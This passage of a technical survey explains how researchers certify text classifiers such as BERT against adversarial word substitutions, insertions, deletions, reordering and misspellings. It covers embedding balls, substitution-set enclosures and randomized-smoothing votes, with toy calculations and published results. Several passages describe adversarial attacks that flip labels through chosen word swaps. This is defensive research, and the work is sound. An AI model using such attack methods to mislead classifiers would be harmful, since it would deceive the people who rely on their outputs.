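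These numbers are averages over three neighbours and many words. A plural, a capitalisation variant or a close spelling may be much nearer than the mean, so a ball with a radius below the mean may still contain real words. The 0.173 from Shi and colleagues also can't be compared directly with the 1.16 from BERT, because the first comes from a table of 256 coordinates that they trained from scratch and the second from a different table with its own scale. A valid comparison needs the certified radius and the neighbour distances from the same model.

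The measurements also don't distinguish synonyms from other neighbours. The idea that synonyms lie close together is common in this literature. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, states that similar words tend to have close numerical representations, and warns that its way of enclosing a set of synonyms can be arbitrarily bad if their representations are not close.

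Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) propose a defence called Text-RS in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*. They plotted the ℓ2 distance in GloVe between each word in a film-review dataset and each of its first four synonyms. Most distances clustered around the mean, and the mean was similar for all four synonyms. The researchers concluded that continuous noise on the vectors can stand in for word substitution, and based Text-RS on this.

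The evidence that a word's synonyms lie inside the ball is weaker than it looks. Papers typically define the synonyms as the word's nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in GloVe, after an adjustment called counter-fitting, so they are close by construction. An independent test would take synonym pairs from a dictionary or from human judges and compare their distances with those of antonyms and unrelated words. Text-RS partly avoids the problem by changing the embedding table during training. One term in its objective pulls the listed synonyms together and pushes randomly chosen other words away, so the premise that synonyms are close can hold better in the trained model than it did in GloVe.

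Text-RS also states its guarantee in terms of word distance, which makes the coverage condition explicit. The method adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors many times and takes the most common label. Suppose that under noise of standard deviation σ the top label has probability at least p_A and every other label at most p_B. The majority label then stays the same for any replacement whose distance from the original word is below

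r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, r is 1.28σ. If σ equals the distance to the farthest listed synonym, the radius covers all of them. With 0.8 and 0.2, r is only 0.84σ, and the farthest synonym is outside.

Training can also reduce the noise. Zhang and colleagues multiply the variance by a learned factor between 0 and 1, and a factor of 0.25 halves the standard deviation. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius then falls to 0.64 of the farthest synonym's distance. The guarantee's coverage of synonyms therefore has to be checked word by word. Their experiments measure accuracy under attack, not how many synonyms the guarantee covers. On film reviews, Text-RS raised a BERT classifier's accuracy under one strong attack from 10.5% to 38.3%, which is evidence of better robustness.

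Counter-fitting is another way to make distances follow meaning more closely, by moving synonyms together and antonyms apart in an existing embedding table. La Malfa and colleagues compared certified ℓ∞ radii with and without it on AG News, a collection of news texts sorted by topic. The average radius rose from 0.026 to 0.088 for a table with 10 coordinates, but fell from 0.050 to 0.033 for a 50-coordinate GloVe table trained on Twitter. Counter-fitting changes both sides of the coverage condition, and they do not report how far the synonyms moved, so we can't tell from the radii alone whether the balls contain more synonyms than before.

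### Balls that do contain other words

In the same paper, La Malfa and colleagues give the clearest case of a ball certificate covering real substitutions. They compute lower and upper bounds on a text's true safe radius, which they call the maximal safe radius. The lower bound comes from a verifier, and the upper bound comes from a search for plausible replacement words. In their illustration, the certified ball around "strange" contains "odd", so that replacement is safe. "Timeless" lies between the two bounds, where the method gives no guarantee.

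The experiments used convolutional and recurrent networks, two older designs that are easier to verify than transformers. For some film reviews and some words, the certified radius was larger than the diameter of the embedding table. The ball then contains every word in the vocabulary, so by the coverage condition, the certificate proves that no single-word replacement at that position can change the label.

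It occurred with very small embeddings. The models that achieved it used a table of 10 coordinates trained on the sentiment task itself, with texts of up to 100 words. On the shorter SST sentences, the average certified radius as a share of the diameter fell quickly as coordinates were added:

| Coordinates per word | Certified ℓ2 radius as a share of the diameter |
|---|---|
| 5 | 27.8% |
| 10 | 14.1% |
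| 25 | 2.3% |
| 50 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

Classifiers with the smallest tables were less accurate on SST, where the one with 5 coordinates scored 75.0% and the one with 100 scored 81.8%. They were not less accurate on the longer film reviews. The diameter is a rough measure, since a word's neighbours are much closer to it than the far side of the table, and a ball at 2% of the diameter might still contain some of them. Even so, BERT uses 768 coordinates, far more than 10.

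With 50-dimensional GloVe embeddings on SST, the average certified radius was 0.053. The search found a replacement that changed the label for roughly 37% of words, and the closest such replacement was 0.385 away on average, about seven times the certified radius. For example, replacing "art" with "graffiti" in the review "this is art paying homage to art" changed its label from positive to negative. The search tries a limited number of nearby words and filters them by grammatical type, so it can miss replacements that a full enumeration would find.

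There appears to be no published count of the vocabulary words inside certified balls, except in the cases where the ball covers the whole table. The omission is odd because the count takes little computation. For one position in BERT, it requires subtracting one row from each of the others, about 23 million subtractions, and comparing the resulting distances with ε. Printing this count next to each average radius would let readers judge how many substitutions the certificates cover.

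The most comparable published figure is for whole sentences. In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) tried to verify a classifier that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. They turned each sentence into a single vector of 384 numbers and verified a small network that takes these vectors as input. The largest ℓ∞ ball they could certify had a radius of 0.001, while the closest sentences in their data were 0.05 apart.

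Casadio and colleagues do not specify the norm of the 0.05, but either way, no certified ball of that size contained a second sentence from the data. Even if the distance is in ℓ2, two vectors 0.05 apart must differ by at least 0.0026 in some coordinate, which puts each outside a ball centered on the other. Casadio and colleagues conclude that ball verification has no practical use at this radius. A sentence that is not in their data could still lie closer, and they ask whether one can check an arbitrary region for meaningful sentences. That check is easy for single words, because the vocabulary is a list.

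### What a failed certificate can mean

A verifier returns "not verified" in three different situations, which occur at different radii around "good" in the toy classifier.

| Radius | What the ball contains | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | only vectors with a positive label | the bounds are too loose |
| 0.70 | some vectors with a negative label, but no word except "good" | an unsafe vector exists, but no unsafe substitution |
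| 0.73 | the word "bad" as well | a real substitution changes the label |

The failure to certify reveals a problem with text only at radius 0.73. At 0.60, a better verifier would succeed. At 0.70, no sound verifier can, even though the ball contains no word that could replace "good". La Malfa and Kwiatkowska object to continuous robustness because a small region of harmful vectors that are not words can stop the ball from growing, even when all the replacements around it are safe.

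When certification fails at one position, a few checks can narrow down the cause. Running the model on every vocabulary word inside the ball shows whether any substitution there changes the label. If none does, an attack can search the rest of the ball for a vector that does. If the attack finds one, even a better verifier could not certify the ball. If it finds nothing, the cause remains unknown unless the network is small enough for an exact verifier.

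Casadio and colleagues ran into this ambiguity when they tried to verify boxes, as well as balls, drawn around groups of sentences that ask about the robot's identity. The classifier correctly labelled all the known sentences of this kind inside the boxes, but the verifier failed on every box. They suspected that the causes were the size of the boxes and the difficulty of computing bounds in 384 dimensions. Reducing the vectors to 30 dimensions let them verify two boxes, one containing six sentences and the other three. The sentences within each box differed by only a character or so.

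The certificates do not show whether larger balls contain real counterexamples. On images, verifiers can often certify a radius of about 0.1, a hundred times the radius certified here. Failures to certify radii between these two could come from loose bounds or from actual label changes. Even a proven label change would not show that any real text changes the label until someone found a sentence at that point.

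## Certificates built from lists of allowed word substitutions

A verifier can also start from words instead of vectors. For each word in a text, someone writes a finite list of words that may replace it, called its substitution set. The verifier builds a region, called an enclosure, around the embeddings of those words and tries to prove that the label is the same everywhere inside. If it succeeds, it has used the region to prove a claim about texts, namely that no combination of listed words changes the label.

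This approach can certify the substitution of "decent" for "good", which balls around "good" could not. In the toy classifier, the margin is 2a + b − 1, with "good" at (1, 0.5) and "decent" at (0.3, 0.8). Suppose the substitution set contains only these two words. The smallest axis-aligned box around their embeddings runs from 0.3 to 1 in a and from 0.5 to 0.8 in b. Both weights are positive, so the margin is smallest at the corner (0.3, 0.5), where it is 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.1. The margin is therefore positive throughout the box, and the verifier can certify the substitution. The box excludes "bad", at (0.4, 0.1), which lies inside any ball centred on "good" that reaches "decent".

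### Why the proof covers every combination

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, used boxes of this kind for film reviews. They write S(x, i) for the words allowed at position i of a text x, including the original word. The perturbation set contains every text whose word at each position comes from that position's list. In coordinate j, the box at position i runs from

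ℓᵢⱼ = min E(w)ⱼ to uᵢⱼ = max E(w)ⱼ, taken over all words w in S(x, i).

Every permitted text uses one listed word at each position, and that word's embedding lies in the position's box. The text's sequence of embeddings therefore lies in the region the verifier checked, so if the margin is positive throughout that region, it is positive for the text. The same argument works for an enclosure of any shape that contains the embeddings of all the listed words.

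If each word has eight alternatives, there are nine choices per position, and 33 such positions allow more than 10³¹ texts. The median review that Jia and colleagues used has about 10³¹ such texts, and the largest count was 10²⁷¹. A computer that classified a million texts per second would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years for the median review. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) gives the same reason for avoiding enumeration, especially for long texts and words with many synonyms.

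As with balls, vectors that are not the embedding of any word can make a proof fail even when all the listed words are safe, but a successful proof still covers every listed word.

### Balls, boxes and hulls

The smallest ball that contains "good" and "decent" is centred halfway between them, at (0.65, 0.65), and has a radius of 0.381. The margin at its centre is 0.95, and the dual-norm formula gives a worst margin of 0.95 − 0.381 × 2.236, or about 0.099. This is positive, so a ball can prove the substitution safe, provided it is not centred on the original word.

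The convex hull is the smallest region that contains the embeddings and every line segment between its own points. For two words, it is the segment joining their embeddings. A linear margin reaches its minimum over the hull at one of the words' embeddings, so the smallest margin on this segment is 0.4, at "decent".

Suppose the list also includes "solid", at (0.7, 0.2). Its margin is 0.6, so all three words are positive.

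| Enclosure | Worst margin for "good" and "decent" | Worst margin with "solid" added |
|---|---|---|
| smallest ℓ2 ball | 0.099 | −0.048 |
| smallest box | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| convex hull | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The box now has a corner at (0.3, 0.2), which combines the low a of "decent" with the low b of "solid". No word lies at that corner, but the margin there is negative, so the proof fails. The smallest ball fails too, though by less. With only two words, the smallest box always fits inside the smallest ball, but with more words either shape can extend beyond the other. The hull lies inside both and gives the exact answer for this linear classifier. In a real network, it is exact only up to the first nonlinear step, and tracking a hull through many layers is much harder than tracking a box.

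Boxes also let every word change at once, which is a drawback when the claim covers only a few changes per text. Suppose a linear classifier reads a 100-word review in which every word has one replacement that lowers the margin by 0.1. An attacker who may change three words can lower the margin by 0.3. But the product of the boxes includes the text with all 100 words changed, so the verifier must allow for a drop of 10.

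*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* encloses whole texts instead of separate words. For one permitted change, the enclosure is a simplex, the convex hull of the original text x₀ and every text p that differs from it by one listed substitution. For up to δ changes, the method moves each p δ times as far from x₀, to x₀ + δ(p − x₀). A text with δ changed words is the average of the δ corners that correspond to its changes, so the stretched simplex contains it.

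In the 100-word example, stretching by three gives a loss of exactly 0.3. When the words have unequal effects, the simplex is looser, because it allows for three times the largest single loss. If the three largest losses are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the true worst case is 0.7, but the simplex allows for 1.5. The method also keeps the simplex only as far as the first layer and uses ordinary intervals after that.

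### Training a model so that the proof succeeds

Proofs over boxes rarely work on classifiers trained in the usual way. Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network this way on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, and could certify only 0.1% of 1,000 test reviews. The model classified 7.9% correctly under a genetic attack, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate texts. In one case, its prediction switched from negative to positive when "discovered" replaced "found" in "I've finally found a movie worse than".

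They then trained networks to minimise an upper limit on the error over the whole box, computed by interval bound propagation. The best network was certified on 74.2% of the reviews and stayed correct on 75.0% under the attack. Each certified percentage counts only reviews that the model classifies correctly for every listed combination. The true share of such reviews lies between the two figures, which are less than one percentage point apart. Adding randomly altered reviews to the training data worked much less well, with 35.2% correct under attack and 0.3% certified.

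Robust training lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. After training, the verifier checked the 1,000 reviews in five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

Part of the gain came from moving the word vectors. The network passes each fixed GloVe vector through a learned layer before the verifier draws the box, so training can arrange the resulting vectors to let a box fit them closely. Without this step, Jia and colleagues could certify at most 52.2% of their development reviews. EIBC, a later training method, adjusts the embeddings more directly, pulling listed synonyms closer together to make the boxes smaller. Dong and colleagues (2021) also use the convex hull of the synonyms, but they search it for harmful points to train against and do not certify the result.

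The experiments in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* show that a proof can fail even when the model is robust. The synonyms come from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and are filtered by part of speech. The lists are short enough that no SST sentence has more than 5,136 variants with up to three changes, so the researchers could run the model on all of them. A normally trained convolutional network classified 84.8% of the original sentences correctly, and 69.8% stayed correct under every permitted change. Interval bounds still failed to prove robustness for most sentences.

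The researchers suspected that the embeddings of the listed synonyms were too far apart, so they switched to counter-fitted embeddings, and the number of sentences they could verify rose by up to 33.2%. Training for verifiability also made the model more robust. It withstood every allowed substitution on 76.5% of sentences, though its accuracy on unaltered sentences fell to 81.7%.

The same exhaustive check found harmful substitutions that attacks had missed. A network trained against one attack scored 76.8% when that attack chose the replacements, but only 74.6% when the researchers tried every permitted text. For sentences this short, enumeration is a good alternative to a certificate, but the researchers found that beyond five substitutions it required too much computation even on SST.

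### Synonym certificates for transformers

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) certified a transformer, which neither of those projects did. It used auto_LiRPA, a software library that computes linear bounds for networks of almost any design. The library can use the same kind of linear lower bound on the margin as the ball certificates. For synonyms, the last step is to evaluate the linear function on the listed words themselves instead of subtracting ε times a dual norm.

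At each position, the verifier finds the listed replacement that lowers the linear function the most. With up to δ swaps, the function can fall by at most the sum of the δ largest drops. Suppose the bound for the original text is 1.0 and the largest drops at four positions are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The verifier succeeds for two swaps, which can lower the bound only to 0.2, but fails for three, which can lower it to zero. Xu and colleagues find the minimum with dynamic programming. They fill in a table one word at a time, and for each number of swaps they record the lower of the values from keeping the current word and from using its worst replacement.

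The experiments used a transformer sentiment classifier on SST-2, the two-label version of SST. The substitution sets contained synonyms checked by a language model. The table gives the percentage of test sentences that the model classified correctly and the verifier could certify. The figures for robust training are averages over five runs.

| Training | Bounds | No swaps | Up to one | Up to three | Up to six |
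|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | intervals | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| ordinary | linear | 82.0 | 65.0 | 44.5 | 38.7 |
| robust | intervals | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| robust | intervals, then linear at the end | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 |

For the ordinary transformer, better bounds raised the certified share at six word swaps from almost nothing to 38.7%, which is close to half of the sentences it classified correctly. For the rest of those sentences, some combination of swaps may change the prediction, or the bounds may still be too loose. When the transformer was trained for robustness, the verifier certified nearly 99% of the correctly classified sentences.

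The interval results are the same for one swap as for six, probably because the boxes allow every listed word to change regardless of the swap limit. If so, these certificates cover more changes than the number in the column heading. The best robust model was 3.5 points less accurate on unaltered sentences than a model with ordinary training. The drop in Jia and colleagues' experiment was larger, at eight points, but the data, lists and architecture were all different.

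Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, later allowed a synonym at every position of long sequences. Their verifier, DeepT, handles two threat models, or kinds of change that a proof can cover, and the results for each establish different things. The *DeepT* code repository lists the two threat models separately: embeddings that move within an ℓp ball, and texts in which each word may be replaced by a synonym.

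DeepT computes its bounds with zonotopes, which represent each number in the network as a central value plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. In the toy box, a becomes 0.65 + 0.35u and b becomes 0.65 + 0.15v. If a later calculation subtracts a from itself, the u terms cancel, which avoids the error that comes from using plain intervals. Boxes are zonotopes, but ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls generally are not, so Bonaert and colleagues extended the method to let some groups of unknowns obey an ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit.

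DeepT certified embedding balls with radii on average 28 times larger than those of the best earlier verifier. This factor compares only distances between vectors, so it does not measure how many synonyms the balls contain.

For synonym attacks, Bonaert and colleagues report a high success rate on sequences where enumeration would take 100 to 1,000 times as long. A one-minute proof would therefore replace roughly two to 17 hours of enumeration. The saving is useful, but enumeration could also have checked those sequences, given enough time. The median IMDB review in the earlier work has far too many variants to enumerate.

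Like balls, enclosures do not directly cover changes in token count, so a list for BERT cannot simply include a replacement that WordPiece splits into more or fewer tokens than the original word. The word-level models that Jia and colleagues certified do not have this problem.

### Certificates from random votes

Smoothing, which Text-RS applies to word vectors, gets a certificate from a vote over many random variants of a text, without computing bounds inside the network. A text and a similar altered version produce many of the same variants, so their votes can differ only by a limited amount. If the original text's winning label leads by more than that amount, it also wins for the altered version.

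*SAFER* (2020) applies this idea to substitutions from a synonym table. It treats the classifier as a black box and uses only its predicted labels, so the proof applies to models of any size or design. The proof also holds when the tokeniser splits words into pieces, because the substitutions take place before the tokeniser runs.

The guarantee applies to the voting classifier, not to the original model's answer on a single text. It is also statistical. There are too many random variants to run them all, so the method estimates the vote from a sample, which introduces sampling error that an enclosure proof does not have. The method allows for this error, and each certificate holds with a stated confidence. At 99.9% confidence, up to about one certificate in a thousand could be wrong because the sample was unrepresentative.

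RanMASK, a method by Zeng and colleagues (2021), needs no synonym list. It hides random words behind a mask token and takes a vote over the labels of what remains. A changed word can affect one of these runs only if it stays visible. For a text of n words in which s remain visible, changing d words can alter the probability of any label by at most

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n.

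With 20 words and four visible, Δ is 0.2 for one changed word, 0.368 for two and 0.509 for three. Suppose there are two labels and the sample gives a lower bound of 0.9 on the winning label's probability. That label keeps its majority as long as 0.9 − Δ is above 0.5. The difference is 0.532 for two changed words and 0.391 for three, so the certified radius is two words.

A radius of two words is much easier to interpret than an ℓ2 radius of 0.072. It covers any two replacements, including words that no thesaurus lists. The certificate therefore also proves that the vote stays the same when "great" is replaced with "terrible", even though a good classifier should change its answer.

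CISS, another smoothing method for synonym substitutions, adds Gaussian noise to vectors and obtains an ℓ2 radius. As with Text-RS, the guarantee covers only synonyms within that radius. Text-CRS extends smoothing to edits that add, remove or reorder words.

### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

Black-box methods are the main way to certify large language models, whose size and restricted access rule out most bound propagation. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model as the classifier. It has a language model rank the words in a text by importance and keeps a fixed number of them. It then creates variants of the shortened text by replacing random words with similar ones, chosen using the dictionary database WordNet and distances between embeddings. It groups these variants by meaning and keeps only the largest group. The classifier labels each variant in that group, and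 the majority label becomes the prediction.

Their radius counts changed words, as in RanMASK, but the formula multiplies Δ by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that represents how well the filled-in words preserve the meaning. In the 20-word example, the same votes give a radius of two words when γ = 1 and six when γ = 0.5. The larger radius is valid only if the smaller γ holds for every altered text in range, including any that an attacker picks.

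That condition is hard to meet because of how CluCERT fills the gaps. In RanMASK, a masked word has no further influence on the run, but CluCERT fills the gap with a substitute for the masked word, so changing the original word can change the substitute and still affect the vote. Any valid γ has to account for this influence. Wang and colleagues' theorem that clustering increases the radius also requires clustering to raise the probability of the correct label and lower the probabilities of the others.

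The radius also applies to the shortened text. Changing one word in the original could alter the importance ranking, which might bring a different word into the shortened text and shift the words after it, so a single edit could change several positions. A guarantee for the original text therefore requires a separate argument that the ranking does not change.

*ProCerDCL* (2026) computes certificates for full-size BERT-base on SST-2 and AG News, and for the smaller DistilBERT on SST-2. It mainly studies whether deep-learning compilers, which optimise trained networks for particular hardware, change the networks' behaviour. In the text experiments, each token changes with probability p to one of its ten nearest embedding neighbours, and the length stays fixed.

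These certificates apply to random changes and allow a small share of the altered texts to get a different label, as long as that share stays below a threshold. This helps estimate how a model copes with noise, but an attacker who can choose the replacements might pick exactly the texts that get a different label. *ProCerDCL* therefore makes a weaker claim than the enclosure proofs, which lets it cover a larger model.

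### When the list is wrong or incomplete

Every certificate that relies on a substitution set takes the list as given. The verifier proves that the label stays the same under the listed substitutions, but it cannot check whether they preserve meaning. Many words are interchangeable only in some contexts. For example, a list might pair "unpredictable" with "erratic", but "an unpredictable plot" is usually praise and "an erratic plot" is usually a complaint. A certificate that covers both phrases proves that the classifier gives them the same label despite this difference.

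Some of the published examples have the same problem. In the exhaustive search on SST, replacing "fails loudly" with "fails aloud" changed a negative label to positive. The new label is wrong, but a reviewer would be unlikely to write "fails aloud". Listing the two words as substitutes is reasonable for some of their uses, and a part-of-speech filter allows the swap because both are adverbs.

Wang and colleagues show a language model changing its label from positive to mixed when the word describing an airline's response changes from "thoughtful" to "polite". They treat this as a potential error, but a reader could defend the change because "polite" praises the airline less. Jia and colleagues include "best" to "better" among their examples of harmless substitutions, yet "one of the better films" is weaker praise than "one of the best films". That substitution probably wouldn't change a binary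 label, but it could matter if the classifier had to predict a star rating.

Jia and colleagues limit each word's list to at most eight nearest neighbours within a maximum distance in a counter-fitted space, and use a language model to exclude replacements that make the text much less probable. Human judges had found that similar substitutions in an earlier attack generally preserved the label. Jia and colleagues also compare each replacement with the original sentence and do not allow a replacement to be replaced again, because the meaning can drift at each step.

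To measure how far repeated substitutions can drift, researchers linked every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its neighbours, and those words to their own neighbours. This put 19,122 words in one group, including "good", "excellent", "bad" and "terrible". A certificate for the original review covers only the listed neighbours of each original word, so a second round of edits can produce a review outside the perturbation set even if each edit uses a listed neighbour.

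The language-model filter also scores each replacement separately in the original sentence, while the certificate covers texts in which many words have changed at once. Two replacements that each work alone may be awkward or misleading together. One attack that changed 15 words in a review turned "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky".

Missing substitutes are harder to notice than bad ones. In the same vocabulary, 24,389 words had no neighbours at all. The list for each of these contains only the original word, so the certificate covers no substitution where that word appears. For other words, the cut-off at eight may leave out a ninth substitute that people would use just as readily. A review can therefore count as certified against all listed substitutions even if most of its words have no listed substitutes. This is possible even for a review of several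 hundred words with the median 10³¹ variants, since about 33 words with full lists are enough to produce that many.

An enclosure sometimes covers an unlisted word. If "pleasant" were at (0.8, 0.6) in the toy vocabulary, it would lie inside the box around "good" and "decent", and the certificate would apply to it too. This is easy to check, because a word is inside the box if each of its coordinates is within the box's limits. In a model with 768 coordinates, all 768 must be within the limits, so unlisted words probably rarely fall inside unless the box is wide.

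A longer list covers more substitutions but makes the proof harder. In the toy example, the box certificate fails once "solid" is added to the list, even though "solid" is a reasonable substitute and the classifier labels it correctly. Robust training can recover some of these proofs, but pulling more words together in the embedding space also makes them harder for the classifier to tell apart. If the list wrongly pairs words such as "unpredictable" and "erratic", training teaches the model to ignore differences it needs to choose the right label.

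## Insertions, deletions, reordering and misspellings

A substitution set leaves the number of words unchanged, but people also add, drop, move and mistype words. Adding or removing a word takes a text outside an embedding ball of any radius. Reordering words usually takes it outside any ball that a verifier can certify, and a misspelling can have either effect.

### An extra word adds a row

BERT receives "a great film with lossless audio" as a matrix with nine rows of 768 numbers. Inserting "really" before "great" adds a tenth row. An ℓp distance is calculated by subtracting one matrix from the other entry by entry, so it is undefined between matrices of different shapes. Even a ball of infinite radius around the first review would contain only matrices with nine rows, and so would exclude the second review.

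*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) explains that earlier verifiers, including those of Shi, Jia and Bonaert and their colleagues, handled only replacements because bound propagation needs an input of fixed length. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker can void a synonym certificate by inserting a single word.

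An insertion also changes existing rows. In the longer review, "great" moves from the third row to the fourth, so the model adds a different position vector to it. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) illustrates this with a deletion. In the text "to the", the second row is t₂ + p₂, the token vector for "the" plus the second position vector. Deleting "to" moves "the" to the first position, so its row should become t₂ + p₁. A verifier that only dropped the first row would be checking an input that no text produces.

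### One extra letter

Misspellings can change the shape too. BERT's tokeniser splits a word by taking the longest opening piece that is in its vocabulary, then repeating this on the rest. The vocabulary has "great" but not "greatt", so the misspelled word becomes two tokens, "great" and a "t" marked as a continuation. The first two rows of the review, the classification token and "a", do not change.

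| Row | "great" | "greatt" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | great | great |
| 4 | film | t (continuation) |
| 5 | with | film |
| 6 | loss | with |
| 7 | less (continuation) | loss |
| 8 | audio | less (continuation) |
| 9 | separator | audio |
| 10 | no row | separator |

One extra letter has added a row and put a different token in six others.

Some misspellings leave the number of rows unchanged. Dropping the second "s" from "lossless" gives "losless", which the tokeniser splits into "los" and "less". The review still has nine rows, but the sixth is now "los", which is also the first token of "Los Angeles". Typing "firm" for "film" also swaps one vocabulary token for another. A ball certificate can cover these cases if the new embedding is close enough to the old one, but the lookup does not depend on spelling, so a one-letter difference does not guarantee a short distance between embeddings.

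### Changing the order

Reordering whole words keeps the shape of the matrix but changes several rows at once, each by the distance between two words. The two-word toy classifier has the margin 2a₁ + b₁ + 2a₂ + b₂ − 1, with "good" at (1, 0.5) and "film" at (0, 0). Changing "good film" to "film good" moves both rows by 1.118. When both rows can move, the largest safe ball around each has a radius of 0.335, less than a third of that distance.

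But this classifier gives both positions the same weights, so its margin is 1.5 in either order. No verifier can certify a ball large enough to include the swap, because that ball also contains vectors with a negative margin.

Moving one word a long way also shifts every word it passes. Real classifiers are sensitive to reordering. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) cites tests on five datasets in which reordering a few consecutive words lowered BERT's accuracy by 15.4% on average.

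### Whether padding or a larger ball would help

Programs often pad texts to a common length with a filler token. If both versions of the review are padded to 16 rows, the distance between them is defined, but the one added word changes eight rows. The row that held "great" now holds "really", the row that held "film" now holds "great", and so on down to the first padding row, which now holds the separator.

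The toy classifier shows how this affects a certificate. Suppose the text is just "good", padded to two positions with the vector (0, 0), which gives a margin of 1.5. The reviewer then adds "decent", at (0.3, 0.8).

| New text | Movement of each row | Safe ℓ2 radius for the rows that move | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| good decent | 0 and 0.854 | 0.671 | 2.9 |
| decent good | 0.762 and 1.118 | 0.335 | 2.9 |

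Both additions make the prediction more firmly positive but lie outside the ball. The distance also depends on where the word is added, even though this classifier ignores word order.

A larger ε does not solve the problem. To include the longer review, the ball has to cover the distance from "great" to "really", from "film" to "great" and between six more such pairs at once. It then also includes every combination of words within those distances. If "terrible" is closer to "great" than "really" is, the ball includes "a terrible film with lossless audio". A sound verifier can't certify that ball for any classifier that labels both this review and the original correctly.

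BERT also normally receives a mask that excludes padding rows from attention. Adding a word switches on one entry of the mask, but an embedding certificate holds the mask fixed. The certificate therefore wouldn't cover the computation BERT runs on the longer input, even if its ball were large enough to contain the new vectors.

### Separating the words from their order

Text-CRS makes better use of padding. Zhang, Hong and colleagues represent a text as a list of embeddings and record their order separately. To insert "really", they write its embedding over the last padding embedding and change the order to put the word in the right place. Only one embedding changes, and the other words shift only in the recorded order. To delete a word, they overwrite it with padding and move that padding to the end. If the text already fills all n positions, an insertion pushes the last word out.

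The certificate comes from a vote, as in the smoothing methods for synonyms. For reordering, the method shuffles words at random within groups of size λ and classifies many shuffled versions. If the winning label has probability at least p_A and every other label at most p_B, the guarantee covers any reordering in which the distances the words move add up to at most

λ(p_A − p_B).

With λ = 50, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the limit is 40 places, enough for 20 separate swaps of neighbouring words. For deletion, the radius is a number of words.

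The insertion certificate still depends on an embedding ball. It sets one condition on the order and another on the ℓ2 distance between the inserted word and the vector it overwrites, using the same radius formula as Text-RS. Anyone using the certificate therefore has to check each candidate word. Zhang, Hong and colleagues estimate that in BERT's embedding space a radius of 2 covers about 53% of a word's five nearest neighbours and 11% of its nearest 50. Those figures are based on distances between words, but an insertion usually overwrites padding.

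In return, the method works on full-size models. The experiments used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and the 12-layer BERT, with 500 test texts per dataset and 99.9% confidence. On IMDB, the best certified accuracy for BERT was 92.4% for reordering, 90.8% for insertion and 91.4% for deletion, while an ordinary BERT classified 91.5% of the unaltered reviews correctly. These certified percentages include certificates of any radius, and they fall as the required radius grows.

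Huang, Marchant and colleagues argue that a Text-CRS certificate guarantees nothing about arbitrary edits to a text longer than two words. The limit on movement leads to the same threshold. Inserting a word at the front of n positions moves n − 1 vectors by one place each and the new vector by n − 1 places, a total of 2n − 2. The limit is at most n, because λ is at most n, so the insertion exceeds it whenever n is greater than two.

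That limit may be stricter than necessary. When λ equals n, the method shuffles the whole text, so every order of the same words produces the same variants equally often. The vote then cannot depend on word order, and a proof based on this would cover every reordering. But the proof would apply to a classifier that never receives the original order, and an inserted word would still have to meet the distance condition.

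### Voting on shortened texts

*RS-Del* (2023) uses simpler noise that randomly deletes elements of a sequence. It was developed for two-class problems and applied to malware detection. CERT-ED extends it to text and to any number of classes. The certified radius is an edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

Random deletion can cover insertions because it can remove the inserted word. Suppose the method deletes each word with probability 0.9. In 90% of the runs on the longer review, "really" disappears, and what remains is something the original review could have produced with the same probability. One edit can therefore change a label's share of the vote by at most 0.1, and r edits by at most 1 − 0.9ʳ. In the worst case, the winning label loses that much and the runner-up gains it. For a deletion probability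 p, the certified radius is

r = ⌊log_p(1 − (p_A − p_B)/2)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is two edits at p = 0.8, four at 0.9 and nine at 0.95. The larger radii come from votes on much less text. At 0.95, the classifier sees about 12 words of an average IMDB review of 231.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues applied the method to RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and estimated each certificate from 4,000 shortened texts.

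| Data | Average words | Accuracy of ordinary RoBERTa | Accuracy with voting | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin (spam emails) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

Accuracy falls most on IMDB, perhaps because a review's sentiment can depend on a single word such as "not", which the method usually deletes.

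In these experiments, the edits apply to words separated by spaces, before RoBERTa's own tokeniser runs. Misspelling "great" as "greatt" therefore counts as one substitution, however many tokens "greatt" becomes. Moving a word takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion. The median IMDB certificate thus covers two misspellings or one moved word anywhere in the review. It also covers inserting "not", which should change the label of some reviews.

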